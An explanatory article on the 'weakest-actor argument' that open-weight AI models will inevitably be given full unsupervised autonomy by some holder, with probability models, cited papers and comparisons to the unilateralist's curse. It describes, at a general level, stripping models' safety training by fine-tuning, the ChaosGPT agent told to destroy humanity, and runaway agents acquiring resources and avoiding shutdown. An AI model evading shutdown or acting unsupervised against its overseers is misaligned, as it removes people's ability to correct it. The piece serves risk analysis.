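# If anyone can download a powerful AI model, will someone give it full autonomy? The weakest-actor argument

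## What does the weakest-actor argument say?

According to the weakest-actor argument, once many people have a copy of a capable AI model that anyone can download, one of them is nearly certain to let it act without supervision, with money and tools. The danger to everybody would then depend on how careless that person is, and everyone else's precautions would make little difference. The weakest actor is whoever takes the fewest precautions, through error, indifference or malice, and could be a hobbyist or a government. Writers on catastrophic risk from AI have made versions of the argument since 2023, though they share no common name for it. Andrew Dickson stated it most directly, in posts about open models in 2025 and 2026.

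### What a download hands over

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are a very large set of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, but finding good ones is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments requested after a 2023 summit, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

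Most people use a model through a company's service, either a chat application or an interface that takes requests from other software, and the weights stay on the company's servers. The company decides who gets an account, and it can screen inputs and outputs, change the model at any time, and close the account of anyone who abuses it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call such models "open source", but most developers withhold the training code and data. Anyone with a copy is a holder of the model, even if they lack the hardware to run it well.

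A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the model down, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but copies that people have already stored or uploaded elsewhere remain usable. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as a company that runs a service can. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

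Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also point out that a developer cannot observe abuse of a downloaded model or trace an incident to a particular user. Their view carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models. Tse and colleagues add that the safeguards inside a model do not last. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a holder can undo this by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a small number of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated even advanced methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Anyone who removes the safeguards can then publish the result, and other people need no skill to get an unguarded copy. Because these problems cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore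 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

The properties that worry these writers are also the reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers outside the company can examine the model's internals, a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt it. Tse and colleagues also mention that security teams can run such models on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities, and that publishing weights spreads power over AI more widely. Bengio and colleagues say the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the people deciding will tolerate. The weakest-actor argument is about models that are capable enough, wherever that threshold lies.

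### Agents, scaffolds and grants

A language model on its own produces an answer and stops. To make it act, someone adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model memory and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs it in a loop. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which chooses an action, carries it out, reads the result and chooses again. Users of AutoGPT, a popular early scaffold from 2023, only had to supply a general goal, and the model then wrote a plan and worked through it step by step.

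Somebody decides how much freedom an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy, which people tend to confuse. It defines agency as the capacity to act, which grows with the tools an agent has, and autonomy as the extent to which its designers have built it to operate without the user. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

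They illustrate the difference with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and its tools the same at every level. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At the second-highest level, the agent plans and does the research itself but stops when it needs a password or approval. At the highest level, it delivers a finished report, and until then the user can only read a log or press an emergency off-switch. A company that sells an agent as a service chooses the level for its customers, whereas anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model chooses it themselves.

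In the weakest-actor argument, full autonomy goes a little beyond that top level. The agent acts with money and tools, nobody approves its steps, and nobody who would stop it is watching. A grant is one holder's decision to give a model this autonomy.

A trader in used camera lenses might download an open-weight model and set it up to browse listings, send email and make payments. For the first month, the trader approves every purchase, but this becomes a chore and nearly all the purchases turn out fine. The trader then switches off the approvals, puts $5,000 in the agent's payment account, leaves it logged in to the shop's email and marketplace accounts, tells it to grow the business, and goes on holiday. This is a grant of autonomy, because the agent now has money and tools and can act without approval. The computer can still be switched off, but nobody is there to do it. Most grants like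 this would end in a few bad purchases, but the argument is about the rare one that ends much worse.

The trader meant no harm and did not make a very deliberate choice. Feng and colleagues raise this drift as an open problem for agents that ask users only for approval, since users lose interest and start approving requests without scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues describe a related tendency, automation bias, in which people trust automated systems too much.

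*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses "fully autonomous" differently, to describe systems that write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. A person could still watch such a system closely, in which case it would not have been granted full autonomy in the sense above. The paper's reason for opposing full autonomy, that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system", still applies to the trader. All four writers work at Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models, so their position is unlikely to come from hostility to openness.

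A customer of a closed service can also give a model full autonomy, but the provider may notice something odd and can cut the agent off. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own machine, no provider is there to notice or intervene.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Many parties hold a capable open-weight model.
2. Nobody can screen them. No one chooses who gets a copy, and no one can take it back from a person who turns out to be reckless.
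3. Each holder has some chance, over a given period, of making a grant.
4. A single grant can be enough to cause great harm.
5. Therefore the risk depends on the least careful holder.

Few people would dispute that many parties hold such models, but the number of downloads overstates how many can run one at scale. The premise that nobody screens these holders applies only to models that anyone can download. It is false when a developer gives copies only to vetted researchers or keeps the model behind a service, at least until somebody leaks or steals the weights. Any discussion of which measures would change the outcome has to start with how the model is released.

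The argument depends mostly on the premise that each holder of a model might grant it full autonomy. If each holder's chance of doing so is small enough, or their decisions depend closely enough on one another, it is no longer nearly certain that someone will. Incentives also matter, since a grant that makes money will attract more holders than one that merely amuses them. Holders have had capable open models for some years, so what they have done with them is also relevant.

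Whether one careless person giving an agent full autonomy is enough to cause damage depends on the agent and the world it acts in. The agent has to find money and computing power, get past other people's security and avoid being shut down for long enough to do damage, and it may fail at any of these.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The argument also assumes that nobody else can step in, though proponents tend to leave this unstated. If better-equipped and more careful actors can find and stop a runaway agent, or repair the harm quickly, then the risk depends on them as much as on the person who gave it autonomy.

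### Who has made it

Three texts from 2023 contain the idea that one person is enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* (2023) discussed ChaosGPT, an AutoGPT agent that somebody had instructed to "destroy humanity", and concluded that if anyone ever builds AIs capable of severe harm, "it only takes one person to ask it to cause that harm." The newsletter called this an example of the unilateralist's curse, but that idea is about well-meaning people who can each act alone, so it fits poorly with a person who asks for destruction. The remark covers only malicious use, and it depends on a capability that, as the newsletter made clear, ChaosGPT did not have.

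Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research and later the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, argues that people who would want such a system exist, but they are fairly rare and lack the means to create one. Once a recipe for a rogue AI is publicly available, they have the means, and "it is enough that one or a few genocidal humans" follow it. Bengio expects open-source models to help supply the recipe. If hardware keeps getting cheaper, any hacker could give a downloaded model their own standing instructions, from get-rich schemes to orders for mass murder.

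In the essay, Bengio accepts the objection that being able to build a rogue AI does not mean anyone will. He then describes who might build one. Some would do it with genocidal intent, but companies and armies might also do it unintentionally by giving their systems more autonomy to beat a competitor. Later versions of the argument handle this step less carefully.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, come closest to stating the argument in its general form. They write that when many actors have access to a powerful technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation", and that "recklessness can be equally dangerous". In their account, people might set an AI loose on purpose because they want to do harm, because they think AI should develop as fast as possible with no restrictions, or because they become attached to a chatbot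 and conclude that it deserves its freedom.

Dickson's posts combine these points and apply them to open weights. In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, Dickson (2025) criticised *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, for setting almost everything important inside one or two companies and governments. Dickson argued that far more people will have access to models not much weaker than the best. Dickson considers it almost certain that more of these people will follow ChaosGPT's example in "recklessly and intentionally relinquishing control of their AI agents", while others run agents without safeguards in financial markets or cyberattacks to gain money or power.

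Dickson puts the argument most strongly in the comments, in an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast. Developers in the forecast worry about losing control of their own most advanced systems. Dickson argued that once open models reach the same capabilities, a loss of control is "essentially guaranteed in open models", because some developers will run them with few or no safeguards and some owners will deliberately give them autonomy. Dickson does not estimate how many such people there are or how likely each is to do it. The guarantee depends on a great many people having the models. Dickson also assumes, without discussing it, that once somebody lets an agent go, nobody can get it back under control.

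A year later, Dickson (2026), in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had proposed defences including training models to behave well, filtering their output and keeping them away from dangerous people. Dickson argues that open weights defeat each of these. Anyone with the weights can remove the trained-in behaviour and switch off the filter, and dangerous people have access from the start because anyone can download the model anonymously. Even if a company like Anthropic keeps perfect control of its own systems, a wide variety of other actors will deploy open ones, many with "few or no control-related defenses".

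The people making this argument do not oppose open models. Dickson calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods, says open models are among the few checks on the power of the leading AI companies, and does not support regulating them today. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands could entrench a totalitarian government. Both treat the argument as a reason for alarm about an unsolved trade-off.

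### Acting alone, twice

A single party can decide the matter at two points, and the first is the model's release. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a research team eager to publish a model with biological skills because it could speed up medicine. Other teams may think this is a mistake, but their restraint makes no difference once the weights are public, so the "least risk-averse research group" decides for all of them. Dickson makes the same point about AI companies, arguing that if the public has even one powerful open model, the risk is roughly the same as if every model of that class were open.

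The other moment is use, after the release, when any holder can grant the model autonomy without asking the developer or the other holders. Tse and colleagues sort the people whom a release reaches into four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a model developer's. A release reaches all four at once, and there is no way to give one group access while keeping another out.

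The two moments call for different remedies. Only a modest number of organisations can train a frontier model, and they have names and reputations and can be contacted by governments. An agreement among these developers could in principle prevent the problem for a given generation of models, but only if every capable developer keeps to it. If even one breaks it, the problem passes to the people who hold copies of the model, and agreement among them is hopeless because they are numerous and often anonymous.

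### Three conclusions that need different evidence

People who make or attack the argument often conflate three conclusions. The most modest is that someone will try to give a model full autonomy. This is easy to believe if enough people have the model and some of them are willing, and someone has already given an agent, ChaosGPT, a destructive goal for no obvious gain. This conclusion leaves open whether the attempt would have any effect.

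A stronger conclusion is that someone with enough resources to matter will try. That requires a holder who is both careless and well resourced. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk from frontier models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But once one skilled team has stripped a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, others no longer need the expertise for that step. They still need hardware, but they can rent it from a cloud company if they have the money. The number of holders who could make a dangerous grant of autonomy seems much smaller than the number of downloads, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of it.

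The argument's most ambitious conclusion, that the weakest actor determines the total risk, is false if the danger is spread thinly over many holders. Suppose a thousand firms each run a slightly unsafe agent. Reforming the worst firm would barely change the total risk, which would depend more on the number of firms than on the character of any one. Hendrycks and colleagues reason this way about biology. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number. This model of risk supports reducing the number of capable holders, whereas the weakest-actor model supports finding some way to reach the most reckless.

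The ambitious conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody can intervene, which Kokotajlo and Dickson disagree about. Kokotajlo thinks, without much confidence, that governments and companies will by then have far stronger AI systems, which would probably find and shut down a terrorist group using an open model. Dickson replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of the people who use open models, which hardly anyone is willing to advocate and governments could not set up in time.

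Tse and colleagues don't take a side in that dispute. Their framework leaves loss of control off its list of risks that open release makes worse because they find no substantial evidence that it does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. That is a reasonable rule for a risk framework, but the lack of evidence so far is only weak evidence against Dickson, because the event Dickson fears would be rare and would require models more capable than most of those people have been able to download.

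## When does "someone will do it" become nearly certain?

Whether a grant of full autonomy is nearly certain depends mainly on N, the number of holders of the model, and p, the chance that a given holder makes such a grant within a year. A large enough N makes up for a tiny p, but how large N has to be depends on p, which nobody has measured.

It is easiest to start with the chance that nobody makes a grant. Each holder refrains with a chance of 1 − p. If the holders decide independently, the chance that all N of them refrain is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one grant is the remainder:

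1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, so a good approximation is

1 − e^(−Np)

Np is the expected number of grants, and in this approximation the chance of at least one grant depends only on that number. Ten million holders with a one-in-a-million chance each are about as likely to produce a grant as 1,000 holders with a one-in-100 chance each.

Suppose that each year, each holder has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of doing what the lens trader did. With one million holders, the expected number of grants per year is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. It is below 100% because some years would bring two or three grants and others none. The chance rises to 95% with three million holders and to over 99.99% with ten million. But if p is one in 100 million, a million holders give only a 1% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p holders,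 because e^(−3) is about 0.05, so if p is one in 100 million, it takes about 300 million holders.

The most popular open-weight models probably have millions of holders, but download counts are a poor guide to the number. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026), which works out to over 200 Qwen downloads per user. Even if many downloads came through other sites, most must be repeats, and a lot of those are presumably automated. The top 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, while about half of the models there have fewer than 200 downloads each. If a model has 200 holders and p is one in a million, the chance that at least one of them grants it full autonomy is 0.02%, so the argument is weak outside the popular models.

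### When holders differ

The value of p varies between holders. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and worry about the highly motivated few. The formula still works well with the average p, as long as holders decide independently and no single holder's chance is large. For example, if 10,000 enthusiasts each have a one in 10,000 chance and another 990,000 people would never do it, the chance that at least one person does it is 63%, the same as for a million people with a one in a million chance each.

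Differences between holders raise the chance that at least one of them grants a model full autonomy, if some holder's own chance is large. Suppose one of a million holders is sure to do it and the rest are sure not to. The average chance per holder is still one in a million, but the chance that someone does it is 100%. Pointing out that nearly everyone is sensible therefore doesn't answer the argument, because a few people can account for the whole average.

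Independence is a more doubtful assumption, because holders copy one another. If somebody posts instructions, several others may try them the same weekend. Suppose grants come in batches of ten. Three million holders with a p of one in a million would still make three grants a year on average, but that is only 0.3 batches, so the chance of any grant in a given year drops from 95% to 26%. If the average stays the same, imitation makes a first grant less likely, but more grants follow when one happens. However holders' decisions depend on each other, the chance of at least one grant cannot exceed Np, a result called Boole's inequality. If Np is 1%, and p already includes grants made by imitators, the chance of any grant is at most 1%.

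### When nobody knows p

Uncertainty about a p that all holders share weakens the argument much more. Many of the things that make people careless with agents affect everyone at once, such as how easy scaffolds are to use and how much money an unsupervised agent can earn. If an estimate of p is a thousand times too high, it is too high for every holder, and adding holders does not average out the error.

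Suppose a million holders share the same p, which could be anything from one in a billion to one in 10,000, and each tenfold band in that range is equally likely to contain the true value (a log-uniform distribution). The chance of a grant is then about 45%. Because p has only one true value, this figure comes from calculating the chance of a grant for each value p might have and then averaging those chances. Averaging p first, which gives about 8.7 in a million, and putting that into the formula would wrongly give 99.98%.

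| True value of p | Expected grants by a million holders | Average chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.01 to 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0.1 to 1 | 30% |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 100 | nearly 100% |

The two answers differ because the top band accounts for 90% of the average p. In that band a million holders make dozens of grants a year, and the fortieth grant adds as much to the average p as the first. But the chance of at least one grant can't exceed 100%, so the extra grants in the top band can't make up for the bands where a grant probably never happens.

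Adding holders also raises the chance much more slowly than the 3/p rule implies. With the average p, the rule gives a 95% chance at about 350,000 holders. When uncertainty about p is included, the chance is 65% with ten million holders and 84% with 100 million, and it takes nearly 500 million to reach 95%.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) applies the same mathematics to the question of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. In its toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the middle value of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 10^43. When the paper instead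 draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The first calculation made other civilisations seem almost certain because it treated guesses as known values. The weakest-actor argument makes the same mistake if it combines a guess at p with an enormous number of holders.

The log-uniform range is only an illustration, and its bottom end may be too low. Someone who thinks the ChaosGPT episode rules out the two lowest bands would get about 74%. The episode may not rule them out, though, because a person might be more careful with a model that could do damage. Near-certainty requires N times the lowest believable p to be about three or more, so Dickson's claim that a loss of control is nearly guaranteed needs a lower bound on p.

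### Time and further releases

All the figures so far are for one year. If p stays constant and years are independent, T years have the same effect as T times as many holders, and the chance becomes 1 − e^(−NpT). An annual chance of 1% grows to nearly 10% over a decade.

Open weights spread quickly and irreversibly, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes, so the number of holders also tends to grow. Suppose a million new people acquire a capable model every year, all of them keep it, and p is one in 100 million. Over ten years, that is 55 million holder-years, and the chance of at least one grant is 42%. This overstates the growth, because people lose interest in old models and many who download a new one already have its predecessor. But a new release gives existing holders another reason to experiment, and p may rise if the new model is better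 at earning money unsupervised.

When p is unknown, each year without a grant is evidence that p is low. In the log-uniform example, the chance of a grant in the first year is 45%. If that year passes without one, high values of p become much less likely, and the chance for the second year falls to 11%. The total over ten years is still 65%, but most of that risk comes in the first year. A release that changes what agents can do makes this evidence weaker, because the earlier years involved a different model.

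Medical researchers have a rule for interpreting such an absence of cases. If a treatment has harmed none of n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its chance of harm is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the equation behind this rule, (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving the same equation for n gives the 3/p rule. If none of a million holders granted a model full autonomy in a year, the upper limit for p would be about three in a million.

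That assumes somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess treatments, warns that finding no harm does not prove a drug safe, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. Hardly anyone is looking for cases where a person has given a model full autonomy, and an agent running on a computer in someone's spare room may leave no public trace. A catastrophe would be much harder to miss, so its absence is better evidence, but of how likely a catastrophe is rather than how likely someone is to grant full autonomy.

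### From grants to catastrophes

Not every grant of autonomy ends in catastrophe. Let h be the chance that a given grant does. The expected number of catastrophes is then Nph, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−Nph), again assuming independence. Suppose a million holders (N) each have a one-in-10,000 chance (p) of making a grant in a given year. They would make about 100 grants that year, so at least one is almost certain. If h is also one in 10,000, the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 1%.

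A 1% chance a year would still be alarming, but it is far from a guarantee. Proponents can go wrong by assuming that if a grant is certain, disaster is too, and critics by assuming that once a grant is certain, further releases make no difference. The table below shows why the critics' assumption fails. It keeps p at one in a million and h at one in 10,000 while N grows.

| Holders | Expected grants per year | Chance of at least one grant | Chance of a catastrophe |
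|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 100 | practically 100% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% | 9.5% |

Beyond ten million holders, adding more barely changes the chance that at least one of them grants the model full autonomy. But more holders still means more grants, and the chance of a catastrophe rises almost in proportion until it is large. So "someone will do it anyway" is a good reason to stop worrying about one more holder only if the first grant does all the damage.

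The value of h is probably shared across holders even more than p is, because agents running on the same model have much the same abilities and face the same defences. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is good enough for one grant in 100 to end in catastrophe, and a 99% chance that it is not good enough for any grant to do so. The average h is one in 10,000, as before. If 10,000 grants each had that chance independently, a catastrophe would be 63% likely. With the shared uncertainty it is 1% likely, because every grant fails if the model is not good enough. Many failed attempts are then weak evidence that a more capable model would fail too.

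Risk analysts have begun to do this kind of accounting for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the risk from misuse into the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm if it does. Separating actors from attempts matters for grants too, because the formulas above count each holder at most once, but someone who launches 50 unsupervised agents has made 50 grants. Murray and colleagues also ask experts for a range and a best guess for each number, then run simulations that draw from those ranges, which avoids the point-estimate mistake. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the chance that an attack completes every stage and by the harm. Its model of biological attacks develops only the chance of success and gives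 no value for how often people would try. The weakest-actor argument has the same gap, because N and p measure how often people try.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a suitable virus today, and that AI able to coach them through the laboratory work and the planning would raise this to 981,000. The estimated share who would try in a given year ranges from about 0.3 per million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology to 0.02 per million or less among people without a science degree. About one attack in five is estimated to start an epidemic. With these estimates, AI help raises the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% (90% range: 0.15% to 13%). Six subject experts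 and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimate of the chance with AI help was 0.6%.

In these estimates the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, largely because the newcomers are much less likely to try than the specialists. With AI models, risk could also grow more slowly than the number of people with access if the keenest experimenters get them first. Righetti's rates give a rough sense of scale, since they fall inside the log-uniform range above, but they describe people who set out to commit mass murder. Carelessly giving a model full autonomy requires no such intention, so its p is presumably higher, though its h is presumably much lower than one in five.

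### Does the least careful holder set the total?

The weakest-actor argument is based on the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Economists apply the same idea to some shared goods. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian contrasts systems whose reliability depends on the smallest effort anyone makes with systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. A city wall could be either kind, depending on whether its overall strength or the height of its lowest point matters. Varian shows that when some people find effort more burdensome than others, adding people makes sum-of-efforts systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable. This is because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care especially burdensome, and the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on that person's effort.

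The weakest-actor argument fits a sea wall well. The same flood tests every section at once, so the lowest section fails first and the height of the second lowest doesn't matter. People who hold copies of an AI model don't face a shared test like this. Each holder's agent runs separately, so how one agent turns out doesn't reduce the danger from the others.

The risks therefore add up. Suppose a million fairly careful holders each add a one in 10 million chance of catastrophe (p times h for each holder). Together they contribute about 9.5%. A single reckless holder whose chance is 5% contributes less than they do, despite being 500,000 times as dangerous as any one of them. The total risk is 14%. Stopping the reckless holder would lower it to 9.5%, almost the same as the 9.6% that would result from persuading everyone else to halve their risk.

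Engineers had to make a similar correction. *Component/Part Application Analysis* (1977) describes how they once thought of electronic systems as chains and saw little sense in making any part much stronger than the weakest. According to Høyland and Rausand's *A brief history of reliability* (1994), the German team behind the V-1 missile used high-quality parts, but the first ten missiles reportedly still failed. The mathematician Robert Lusser worked out why. If a system needs all its parts, and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. A missile with 1,000 parts that each work 99.9% of the time will work only 37% of the time, although none of its parts is weak. Its 63% chance of failure matches the chance that at least one of a million holders will act when p is one in a million, because in both cases many small, independent chances add up to a large one.

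The weakest actor does dominate when one holder's risk exceeds everyone else's combined. If the reckless holder's chance were 50%, the total would be 55%, most of it from that one person. How lopsided the real distribution is depends on how h varies. If only a few well-equipped holders could do serious damage, the effective number of holders is small, and one careless organisation among them might account for nearly all the risk. If a hobbyist's agent can do as much damage as a company's, the combined risk from the many other holders matters more.

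### Civilisations that do not last

The closest published argument to this whole one is about biotechnology and comes from speculation about alien life. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) proposed that the galaxy seems empty because every species that learns to build rockets soon learns to rewrite its own genetics, and then some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. John Sotos (2019) quantified a related idea in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. Sotos points out that very few people have been able to end civilisation until now, but biotechnology may give that power to thousands or millions.

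Sotos's model has one parameter for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is to its population and another for the civilisation's psychology and social life. These correspond roughly to N and p, with h included because the event is the end of the civilisation. If Np stays constant, the civilisation has the same chance of ending every year, and its median survival time is about 0.69/Np. For a million people with a p of one in 100 million, that is 69 years. Sotos concludes that biotechnology is a near-term threat to human civilisation even with optimistic values for the psychological parameter.

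The model also predicts that after 80 times the median survival time, only one civilisation in 10^24 would be left, because the number of survivors halves with each median survival time and 2^80 is about 10^24. Sotos offers this as an explanation for why we see no signs of other civilisations, since hardly any would survive long enough to colonise other stars.

The prediction depends on all the civilisations having the same rate of self-destruction. If the rates differ, the dangerous civilisations destroy themselves first, and the survivors are increasingly the safe ones. Suppose each civilisation has a million people who could end it and its own p, drawn from the log-uniform range used earlier. The median survival time is then a little under two years. After 80 times that long, about 13% would still exist.

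## Is this the unilateralist's curse?

The weakest-actor argument uses the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse, but most of its assumptions are different, and the remedies for the curse depend on those assumptions. The curse is about people who act because they honestly misjudge whether an act will do good, while the calculations so far apply whatever a holder's reason for giving a model full autonomy. The shared arithmetic makes it easy to treat the argument as a case of the curse, as the Center for AI Safety did with ChaosGPT.

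### The model

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne variant of HIV while working on a vaccine. Publishing the discovery could help people who develop defences or those who want a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

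In their model, N people can each carry out the same act, and it happens if any one of them goes ahead. They all want it to happen only if it would be good for everyone. Nobody knows the act's true value, V*, which is negative if the act does harm. Each person's estimate is V* plus a random error that averages zero and is independent of the other people's errors. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero.

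If V* is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve on which about two thirds of errors lie between −1 and 1), a person acts wrongly only if their error is above 1. This happens about 16% of the time, so each person judges correctly about 84% of the time. The formula for at least one grant applies here too, with p as the chance of a misjudgment, so the chance that at least one of N people acts is 1 − 0.84^N. That is about 50% with four people, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

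The people in this model are unselfish, and their estimates of the act's value are unbiased, too high as often as too low. Harmful acts still go ahead because one person is enough to carry them out, so whoever has the highest estimate decides. The same rule does little damage when the act would do good, because somebody nearly always goes ahead. If each person can instead block a joint project, as any signatory can when a treaty needs every ratification, the most pessimistic person decides and the group does too little.

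The curse is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions. Several companies might bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, each relying on its own survey. If the surveys are right on average, the company with the most optimistic survey wins and has probably paid too much. The overestimate grows with the number of bidders. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.2 standard deviations too high, and the highest of 100 is 2.5 too high. Rational bidders therefore consider what the field is probably worth if everyone else valued it lower, and bid less than their own estimate, which economists call bid shading.

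The same precaution works against the unilateralist's curse. Each person asks how good the act would probably be if nobody else thought it worth doing, and acts only if their estimate clears a threshold above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which V* comes from a standard normal distribution, so that good and bad acts are equally common. The threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. In the two-person case, someone whose estimate is exactly 0.54 should first halve it to 0.27, because half of the variation in the estimates is error. If the other person's estimate was below 0.54, that lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero, so acting is no better or worse on average than not acting.

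When V* is −1, four people who use a threshold of 1 carry out the harmful act 9% of the time instead of 50%. They give up fairly little, since they still carry out an act with a value of +1 94% of the time. But they have to know how many others there are, how noisy everyone's estimates are, and that the others use the same threshold.

The paper's clearest real example of a bad outcome is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home", as well as some hunting. According to *Rooting Out Invasive Species*, the mild winters let the rabbits breed all year, and within a decade there were millions. They ate the slow-growing native plants, and serious erosion followed.

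The case doesn't fit the model neatly, because Austin wanted something to hunt and wasn't judging the common good. Releases of rabbits also differed in their effects. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* recounts that settlers had brought domestic breeds since 1788, and that these had spread only locally. Seventy years of experience with fairly harmless rabbits was poor evidence of what a few wild ones would do.

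### What rational people would do

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse depends on the basic model's assumption that people act naively on their own estimates. The post takes its mathematics from a paper about juries, *Convicting the Innocent* by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998). When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who realises this may treat the others' votes as evidence of guilt and vote to convict despite private doubts. As a result, when unanimity is required, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

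The post applies the same reasoning to the scientists with the HIV variant. It assumes that publication is equally likely to be good or bad, that the two possible mistakes are equally bad, and that each scientist has a private impression that is right with some fixed probability. In an example with 15 scientists, impressions are right 75% of the time, and each scientist publishes whenever their own impression is favourable. A scientist with a favourable impression should notice that their choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which they would do only if their impressions were all unfavourable. One favourable impression against 14 unfavourable ones makes the odds about 1.6 million to one (3^13) that publication is bad. The scientist would do better to stay silent, so publishing on one's own impression alone is not a stable strategy for rational people.

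However, if everyone reasons like this and always keeps quiet, nobody can infer anything from silence. A scientist with a favourable impression should then trust it and publish, but if everyone does that, silence becomes informative again. In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour, each scientist with a favourable impression decides partly by chance, publishing about 15% of the time. The favourable impression makes the odds three to one that publication is good. Each colleague's silence is slightly more likely if publication is bad, and 14 silences together reduce the odds by a factor of three. That leaves even odds, so the scientist has no reason to prefer either choice.

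The next table compares this equilibrium with other ways for the 15 scientists to decide.

| How the 15 scientists decide | Harmful discovery published | Good discovery suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any favourable impression | 99% | practically 0% |
| Each acts on a favourable impression 15% of the time | 43% | 18% |
| One scientist decides for everybody | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

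Rational restraint does much better than naivety at stopping harmful publications, but is still worse overall than letting one scientist decide. Voting is far better, as the post also concludes.

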